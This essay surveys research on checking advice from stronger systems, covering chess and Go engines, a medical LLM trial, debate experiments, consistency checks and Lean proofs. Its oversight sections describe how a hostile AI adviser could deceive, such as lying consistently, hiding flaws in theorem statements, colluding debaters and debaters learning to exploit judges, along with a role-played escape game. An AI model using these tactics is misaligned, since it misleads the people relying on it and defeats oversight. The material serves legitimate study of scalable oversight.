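2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers, *z*. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gives the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at each step *t*, which they wrote as $v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$. The search favoured lists with few weights other than zero, to leave out whatever was irrelevant. Each resulting *v* is a candidate concept.
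3. They checked whether the concept could be taught to a program. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and took a test on the others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked whether the concept was new to people, by testing whether patterns in AlphaZero's games could reproduce *v* more accurately than patterns in grandmasters' games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder.

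About 17 in a thousand candidate concepts would pass both filters. These concepts have no names, and Schut and colleagues warn that their verbal descriptions may miss part of what a concept involves. So they taught the concepts by example, as chess coaches do with sets of puzzles on one theme.

One puzzle shows why a verbal explanation would have been of limited use. The grandmaster moved White's bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero moves it further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn can attack it, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. Grandmasters are familiar with each element of this plan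 but not with the combination.

### What four grandmasters can show

The grandmasters had all held the world championship title in some form. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After, on new puzzles |
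|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players matched AlphaZero's move on 25% of the puzzles at first, and on 47% of new puzzles right after studying examples of the same ideas. Every player improved, but together they still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

The evidence that they learnt these particular concepts is thin. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that standard error looks too small,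 because these results, in whole puzzles and with that average, imply one of at least 0.3. If it is as low as 0.3, the gain is still more than twice as large, so some real improvement is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

Even if a grandmaster did improve, learning the concepts may not have been the cause. After a dozen examples of AlphaZero's play, the grandmaster may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that top players search for unusual ideas anyway. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle the question. The researchers included such a group for the machine pupils, and those trained on examples of a concept learnt it faster than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did not do the same with people, since few players of this strength exist and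 each puzzle took a lot of their time.

Players who have learnt the idea behind an engine's odd moves can tell when it applies, which helps them decide whether to trust the engine. If they have only learnt to expect odd moves, they will accept more odd advice, including bad advice.

Later work suggests that the teaching problem may be hardest in the parts of an engine that contribute most to its strength. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar human ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected the ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the quality of play.

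### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because a whole profession gained access to superhuman programs within a few years. AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program of similar design came out in early 2017. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. Professionals cannot consult these programs during a game, so any improvement in their play comes from what they have learnt and remembered.

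Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used two measures:

- Decision quality: a superhuman program estimates the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have chosen itself. If these are 49% and 52%, the player's move cost 3 percentage points.
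- Novelty: a move is novel if it had not appeared before at that point in the recorded games.

Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore, and that exploring improved their play.

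The timing supports a link with the programs. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, describes a separate analysis by Choi and colleagues. They found that the quality of decisions was fairly stable until the free program came out, then rose by over half a percentage point within a year. The gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

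But players might have improved over those five years for other reasons, such as stronger rivals or other changes in training, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate these from the effect of the programs. The best check comes from Korean professionals who were in the army, without access to the new program. The same review reports that they did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Soldiers may also have had less time to practise, and a group that small could improve somewhat without the change being statistically significant. Still, the comparison makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a general trend.

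Another problem is that the engine that grades players' moves is almost the same program as the one that teaches them. A player who memorises the openings an engine recommends will score well with a similar engine, whether or not they understand the moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying the machine's solutions and passing them on. Copying could also produce the rise in novelty, because a move that a professional learnt from an engine counts as novel if no human had played it before.

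Copying an opening that works helps a Go player win. It does less for the player's ability to judge advice, because memorised moves stop being useful once the opponent does something unexpected. An average over whole games or early moves cannot distinguish memorisation from better judgement. A better test would compare how well professionals handle positions that neither player could have prepared now with how well they did before 2017.

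Go professionals also had unusually good conditions for learning. They practise for years, they can ask the program about any position, and every game ends with a clear result. Someone who asks a language model about a sudden headache has none of these advantages.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do, on a scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and settled the right answers beforehand. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

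| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The models contained the knowledge needed, since they named a relevant condition almost every time when given the full scenario directly. But the rate was over 60 percentage points lower when people used the models.

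Participants often left out important symptoms because they did not know which ones a doctor would ask about. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations, far less often than when they worked alone. Even then, participants often did not pick it out from the other conditions the model suggested. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar terms, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

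A chess engine avoids the first half of this problem because it is given the full position and does not rely on the player to describe it. Most questions people would want to ask a general oracle are more like the medical ones, where the adviser depends on information from a person who does not know what is relevant. Chess experiments will therefore tend to overstate what people gain from advice on such questions.

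Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients did not predict the human participants' failures, which is a reason to be cautious about the skill-compatible chess agents, whose weak partners were all programs. Maia is more likely to resemble people than an untested simulated patient is, because it learnt from millions of human moves, but those people were playing without an adviser.

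The participants were healthy people acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache could describe it in more detail and would have more reason to keep asking questions. The three models date from 2024, so newer ones may help people more, particularly if they ask about missing symptoms before answering. Higher scores on medical exams would not show that they help more, because the models in the trial already did well when tested without users.

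## Tests of cross-checking: debate, consistency and formal proof

The people in the medical trial had honest advisers but no way to test the advice. Such a test matters even more when the adviser may be hostile. The advisee can let a second adviser attack the recommendation, compare the adviser's answers to related questions, or ask for a proof that a computer program can check. These tests work without anyone knowing the right answer beforehand, because each gives the advisee an easier question than whether the advice is good.

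### Two advisers and a judge

In a *debate*, two equally capable advisers defend opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Each debater is trained to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater does best by telling the truth.

Suppose one adviser tells a club player to capture the queen in the stalemate endgame. The other adviser only has to reply that White would then have no legal move, which the player can confirm in seconds. But if refuting a bad move takes twenty moves and branches at each one, the player has to choose between two lines of play they can't follow.

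In the strictest version of the 2018 proposal, the judge only has to settle one small part of the dispute, and that verdict decides the whole debate. In the experiments so far, the judge instead reads everything the debaters wrote and picks a winner.

Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts this adviser will be right half the time, so consultancy is easy to beat. It is harder for debate to beat the judge's unaided answer.

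### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role, mostly members of a university debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 6,300 tokens each. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

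After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability of the right answer and *t* the number of extra rounds. Leaving out the cost of extra rounds, a judge who gave the right answer 90% scored about −0.15, and one who gave it 10% scored −3.3. The scoring therefore rewarded honest probabilities and discouraged judges from simply waiting until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

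*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories but had language models argue. For each turn, a model wrote 16 arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. The table shows how often judges were right.

| Judges and advisers | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | not tested | 74% | 84% |
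| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who have read the stories answer such questions correctly at least 89% of the time, so the human judges came close to that after reading only the debates. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in the advisers' roles and found no difference between debate and a single adviser. They suggest that GPT-4 was worse than people at arguing and deceiving, or that their instructions to it were not good enough.

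Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but selecting more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Judges also became less accurate with the models that Wen and colleagues trained on approval. The mistakes in the human experiment fit this pattern. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. After consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts involved an adviser obscuring the evidence, and advisers who are better at lying would do this more often.

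These results are encouraging, but the judges were at a disadvantage only because they lacked the text, and one genuine quotation could supply what they were missing. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A club player advised by a chess engine already sees the whole board, so no quotation can make up for the engine's greater skill.

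### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared gaps in information with gaps in ability between the advisers and the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the advisers could read an article containing the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was often a weaker model.

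Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks. On the tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat a judge who could read the article. Where nothing was hidden, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. The success in the story experiments may therefore come far more from getting information to the judge than from helping the judge reason.

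Kenton and colleagues also let advisers choose which answer to defend. A judge with a single adviser was equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued against the adviser, the judge did slightly worse if the adviser had chosen correctly and a lot better if it had not.

More recent models have done better on hard problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a strong model solve a programming or logic problem. The same model, acting as a critic, then assessed whether the solution was right, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The paper scored the weaker model by macro-F1, which averages its performance on right solutions with its performance on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

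| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programming) | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

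Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. The difference in ability to solve problems does not explain which pairs benefited. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. The critic was about as good as the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked far less of the work after receiving the criticism, which it took on trust. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone planning to use a critic could test both conditions beforehand.

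Most of the benefit came from a single criticism, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic was free to agree with the solution and nobody had told it to lie, so the experiment shows that a critic can catch honest mistakes but does not show what happens when the critic is hostile.

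### People judging arguments beyond their expertise

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only research into them.

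Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 members. With so few people, guessing alone could produce a score of 57.6%, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

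Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Votes weighted by the judges' confidence were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterwards. Discussing the debate with the other judges added nothing. Among the people who judged debates alone or in groups, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% for verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An advisee could use stated confidence to decide whether to act on a debate, though only 28% of the verdicts met a threshold of 85.

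Weaker language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer conceded more often than a minority with the wrong one. These results matter more for training advisers than for using them, because models often replace people as judges in training.

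The weakest judges may do better if the advisers cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. For one pair of advisers, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. Cooperation also removes the opponent who has a reason to expose a lie, so it is better suited to honest advisers who disagree than to a pair that might include a hostile one.

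### Arguments that win without being right

The way an argument is presented can also sway a judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side pressed an early impression or used a logical fallacy, professional jargon or extra length. These rhetorical devices shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong.

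The uncertainty range is about 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show that any one device works by itself. Liu and colleagues kept only devices that had swayed at least one of six language models, so an average piece of rhetoric would probably have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy, which is the protection that debate is supposed to offer.

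Almost all of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates. Training could improve the honest debater's refutations or teach both debaters to exploit the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gave the first evidence that models exploit an AI judge less after training with debate than after ordinary training on the judge's ratings. They also describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learnt to exploit the judge.

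### How the odds change as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. The overseer's tasks were to judge a debate, find the hidden killer in the party game Mafia, detect a deliberate flaw in a program, and stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

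Engels and colleagues gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. They then related these to the model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn.

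When the gap in ability is wide, a trusted model can also check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than overseeing the final model directly, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each work 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³). The next table gives the estimated chance of success with the best number of steps, when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer. At that gap, Chatbot Arena's users would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

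| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Preventing an escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge learned almost nothing from a debate. Debate looks much safer than the other three games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap grew.

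The reasons differed between games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made little difference. In the programming game, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because weaker ones failed to produce a flawed program that still passed its tests. Among the flaws that did work, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

These percentages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to results from a limited set of models, and because Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect what users like. Engels and colleagues had also instructed the models to deceive. The experiments relied on the assumption that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but two capable systems might work together to deceive the judge.

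### Answers that contradict each other

An advisee with only one adviser can still check that adviser's answers against each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. If the adviser's answers are not related in that way, at least one is wrong.

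Suppose it is White's turn, and the chess engine Leela rates the position at 0.6 for White on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Now swap the two sides, so that Black has White's pieces on the mirrored squares and it is Black's turn. Only the colours have changed, so Black's rating should also be 0.6. If Leela gives 0.1 instead, the club player knows it has made a mistake without understanding anything about the position. The player even knows the least size of the mistake. If the true value is *y* and the two ratings are *a* and *b*, then

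$$|a - b| \le |a - y| + |b - y|$$

so at least one rating is off by half the difference between them, here 0.25. The check does not reveal which rating that is.

Fluri and colleagues applied this and three similar checks to Leela. Playing the only legal move should not change the rating, because the player had no choice. Playing the best move should change it by a tiny amount at most, because the rating is already based on good play. Rotating or mirroring the board should not change it if there are no pawns and castling is impossible.

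| Check | Positions | Ratings differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Rotate or mirror the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |

Large contradictions were rare but could matter. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A deliberate search for failures on rotated boards found up to nine times more large ones than random testing did.

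The same method works on forecasts. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 100%. If a model gives 30% and 45%, the total is 25 points short, so at least one forecast is wrong by 12.5 points or more. GPT-4's totals were off by over 20 points on 10.9% of 175 such pairs, compared with 52.6% for the older GPT-3.5. Rewording the question changed GPT-4's forecast by over 20 points in 12.5% of cases.

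GPT-4 did much worse on a check based on Bayes' rule, failing 58.8% of the time. Suppose it gives event A a 40% chance, B a 50% chance, and A a 60% chance if B happens. Both events then happen 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), so B must have a 75% chance if A happens (0.3/0.4). If GPT-4 gives 50% instead, its answers imply that both happen 20% of the time as well as 30%. The failure rate is high partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two implied chances, so a 4-point difference reached the threshold, compared with 20 points in the other checks. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to current forecasters.

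### A consistent liar

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers can all be wrong too. An engine that rated every position at exactly 0 would pass every chess check in the table. A forecaster that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the Senate check.

A hostile adviser can do more harm by working out the true rating of every position and reporting the opposite, so that 0.6 becomes −0.6. It would still pass tests in which the player swaps the sides, rotates the board or plays the only legal move, because the true ratings pass these tests and the adviser has reversed all of them. It could also recommend losing moves and keep reporting the same high rating after each one, until the opponent gives checkmate. Checkmate would expose the bad advice, but someone who asks an AI adviser about a new drug may not learn the result in time to stop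 using it.

People who lie tend to contradict themselves because they have to remember what they said. Fluri and colleagues mention the hope that it will also be easier for AI systems to be consistent when they tell the truth. But a program that uses a fixed rule to derive its lies from the question has nothing to remember, so it will give the same false answer to anyone who asks.

Training an adviser to pass the checks may not make it more reliable either. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider a question together with its opposite before answering. Its failure rate on such pairs fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes check. The samples are small, but the results give no sign that reducing one kind of contradiction reduces the others.

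Consistency checks are also less reliable for forecasts that people act on. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas a prediction that the bank will survive may persuade them to leave their money there and allow it to survive. Either forecast could come true if published, so a contradiction between them would not prove an error.

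A better test would limit how often a false claim can pass. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol in which a person accepts a model's claim only after it has passed checks that each have a known limit of this kind. If each check lets a false claim through at most one time in five, regardless of what happened earlier, five checks in a row let it through at most about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). The limit must hold regardless of earlier events because the model's answers influence what the person asks next, and a hostile adviser could steer the conversation towards questions it can pass. Swapping the sides in chess is not such a check, since a consistent liar passes it every time.

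### Proofs that a program can check

For mathematics, a much stricter check exists. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer can verify each step. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for instance, the proof would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Define a number as even if it is twice a whole number.
2. Take two even numbers and write them as 2*k* and 2*m*.
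3. Replace 2*k* + 2*m* with 2(*k* + *m*), citing the rule of arithmetic that allows this.
4. Conclude that the sum is twice a whole number, and therefore even.

Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and the permitted rules. It would reject the proof if step 3 had a minus sign instead of the plus. A proof with a million steps takes longer to check but is no harder in principle, even if no person could read it all.

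A proof that Lean accepts is equally good whether a hostile or a friendly adviser wrote it. The verifier in the prover-verifier games was a trained model, which a clever enough argument could fool. Lean's check does not depend on how convincing an argument is, so a hostile adviser gains nothing from confident language. The advisee still has to trust Lean, but it is a single program that many people can inspect and reuse for every proof.

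Before such checking became common, AI proofs needed human graders. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former medallists graded an OpenAI model's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade proofs like these for training. Research papers take much longer to check than competition answers.

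### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The release is a large real-world example of advice that few readers can check. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and the solution to a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result.

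Errors appeared within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Lean catches sign errors, which a tired reader can miss.

About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 215 had no formal version. For those, a reader must either trust the model or check the argument by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain problems. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but Exame notes that this was not an endorsement of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes the claims as OpenAI's own, without independent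 verification.

Even a result with a formal proof needs a human reader, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written, not that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, since there are no negative ones, so a theorem involving subtraction can differ from the one a reader has in mind. An impossible condition is a worse problem, because it makes a theorem true whatever the theorem concludes. Any theorem about every bridge that weighs nothing is true, because there are no such bridges.

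An honest adviser could make such a mistake by accident, while a hostile one would choose to hide its flaw in the statement or the definitions, where Lean would not detect it. Reading these is usually far less work than reading the proof. A school arithmetic statement takes one line, but a problem about operator algebras may depend on long chains of definitions that only specialists understand. Formal proof therefore narrows the gap between adviser and advisee, but an advisee who does not know the field still cannot close it alone.

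Techno-Science adds that a formal proof does not show that a result is new or important. The proof may also teach the reader little. A mathematician who knows only that a theorem is true can build on it, but cannot easily adapt the idea behind its proof to another problem.

A tablebase gives similar certainty for chess endgames, but a full board has too many possible continuations for one to be built. Medicine doesn't even have a complete list of rules. An oracle might correctly prove that a drug is safe in a mathematical model of the body, but the drug could still harm patients if the model left out something that matters in a real body.

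## Trials with people: learning whom to trust

When no proof or tablebase is available, people have to judge the adviser. They already do this with doctors and mechanics, often without learning whether the advice was good. A few experiments have tested how well people do this when the adviser may be trying to make them fail, first with human advisers in chess and later with AI systems.

### A win with help from a liar

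In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a player called Alex played White against a computer while three stronger players advised him in a group chat. Two of the three wanted him to lose. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, estimated US Chess Federation ratings of about 800 to 900 for Alex, 1500 to 1600 for the advisers and 1200 to 1300 for the computer. The advisers were therefore about 700 points stronger than Alex. On these rough figures, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of about 9% playing alone against the computer, and an adviser about 85%.

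The liars made good suggestions at first to avoid detection. The first serious mistake came on move 17, when one of them, Adam, suggested pushing a pawn deep into Black's position. The honest adviser had considered two replies that suited White but missed a third, and therefore argued little against the move. Black played the third, which attacked the bishop guarding the pawn.

On move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. The other liar, Aphyer, privately thought it was the best move, so argued against it, warning that the queen might get trapped and that the honest adviser was probably plotting to help Black. Alex played a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that the danger Aphyer had made up to mislead Alex was real, and that the lie had saved him from what might have been a losing blunder.

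On move 30, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice to reach a simpler endgame that looked winning. The others distrusted it, since a liar could easily have suggested it too. Alex chose another move and won anyway, because the computer kept making mistakes. The honest adviser wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to keep quiet about good moves that looked suspicious. Morris's honest financial adviser has the same reason to hold back a sound recommendation.

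Adam then admitted his role and resigned, which left two candidates for the honest adviser. Alex put 70% on Aphyer.

Alex could win without knowing whom to trust because he mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers. He compared each suggestion with the alternatives, avoided positions that looked risky, and gave weight to moves that all three advisers supported. Because one of the three was honest, a unanimous recommendation always had the honest adviser's support, but this didn't protect him when that adviser was wrong, as on move 21. Alex also said that the advisers often proposed moves he would not have considered but could recognise as good. Recognising good moves becomes harder as the gap in strength between the advisers and the player grows.

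Aphyer had planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later, like the enemy in Sobel's model. This plan requires some idea of when the game will end. Aphyer expected a stronger opponent, and the game ended too soon for the plan to work. Alex already trusted Aphyer, who thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage him. The win is therefore weak evidence that Alex could have withstood a patient liar.

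### A loss in a hurry

Max, the advisee in the second game, was new to chess. He played Black against a computer that Chess.com rates at 1400, which is probably too high. His three advisers were rated about 1900 on the same site. A beginner has no reliable rating, but the gap between Max and his advisers was probably a thousand points or more.

Max struggled with chess notation, the letters and numbers that identify moves, and at least once he moved a different pawn from the one his advisers named. On move 17 the honest adviser, Conor, strongly recommended exchanging queens. The liars, Blake and Henri, preferred a knight move, and Max took their advice. Five moves later, Blake told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was afraid of running out of time and took the rook at once. White's queen then captured Max's queen, and White checkmated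 him on move 34.

A single move refuted that capture. Even a beginner can confirm that an enemy queen can take his own, if someone points it out and he stops to look. Max needed only a few more seconds to check, not a deep understanding of the position, and the game ended with some of its three hours unused.

Afterwards, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He had thought there was only one liar, but when he learnt that there were two, he named Henri as the second with 90% confidence. His mistake may have affected his play. If only one of three advisers is lying, any two who agree must include an honest one, so it would have been reasonable to side with Blake and Henri against Conor on move 17. But when two are lying, the two who agree may be the liars.

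Alex won despite backing a liar. Max identified both liars but lost, though he may have become sure about Blake only after losing his queen, when it was too late to help much.

The wider gap also meant that Max could follow a line of play for only a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. A liar can nearly always find a principle that supports a bad move. Conor's advantage was that his concrete lines worked, but Max could not follow them far enough to see that.

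### Does confusion spoil the test?

The organiser thought that notation trouble and lack of time made the second game a less faithful test. Several readers disagreed. People who consult a system much stronger than themselves will also misread its answers, make slips and run out of time, and a good adviser should anticipate this. Experimenters who remove these problems will overestimate how much people gain from advice.

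The opposing argument is that most legal moves in a typical chess position are bad, so a player who can't reliably make the move he intends would lose even with three honest advisers. Researchers would learn nothing about deception from his defeat. Also, no one would give an important technical decision to a person who lacked the basic skills for it. The critics replied that everyone may lack the basic skills compared with a superhuman adviser.

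Both sides could be partly right. Three honest advisers would probably have stopped the game for a few minutes to teach Max the notation. If an honest adviser among liars can't suggest this because the player might suspect a trick, deception caused some of the confusion. A comparison game with three honest advisers and an equally inexperienced player would show how much.

In another dispute, a reader proposed a defence that the organiser had ruled out, which was to let the advisers play complete games against each other from the current position and have the advisee adopt the winner's move. Liars could win these games only by playing well. The organiser objected that the chess game was supposed to represent decisions that people cannot rehearse, such as whether to carry out a plan on which everyone's survival depends. But a ban on playing out games is hard to enforce, because advisers who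 argue about what happens after a capture are already playing out part of the game. Limiting each adviser to one recommendation and one reply would make the rule clearer.

The organiser ran only these two games. They differed in the players, the opponent, the skill gap and the amount of confusion, so the results cannot show which of these differences mattered.

A test on the same forum in November 2023 had no time limit. Its creator posted two chess positions and wrote the arguments of an honest and a dishonest adviser for each. In the first, Black could exchange queens at once or move the queen to a better square. Three of the five readers who answered chose the exchange, which was the weaker move. One of the three had a US federation rating of 2100 and was a better player than the test's creator. Another at first agreed with the honest adviser but became suspicious of a long line of play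 that was impossible to verify. One of the two who chose correctly had guessed that such an odd move must have come from a computer.

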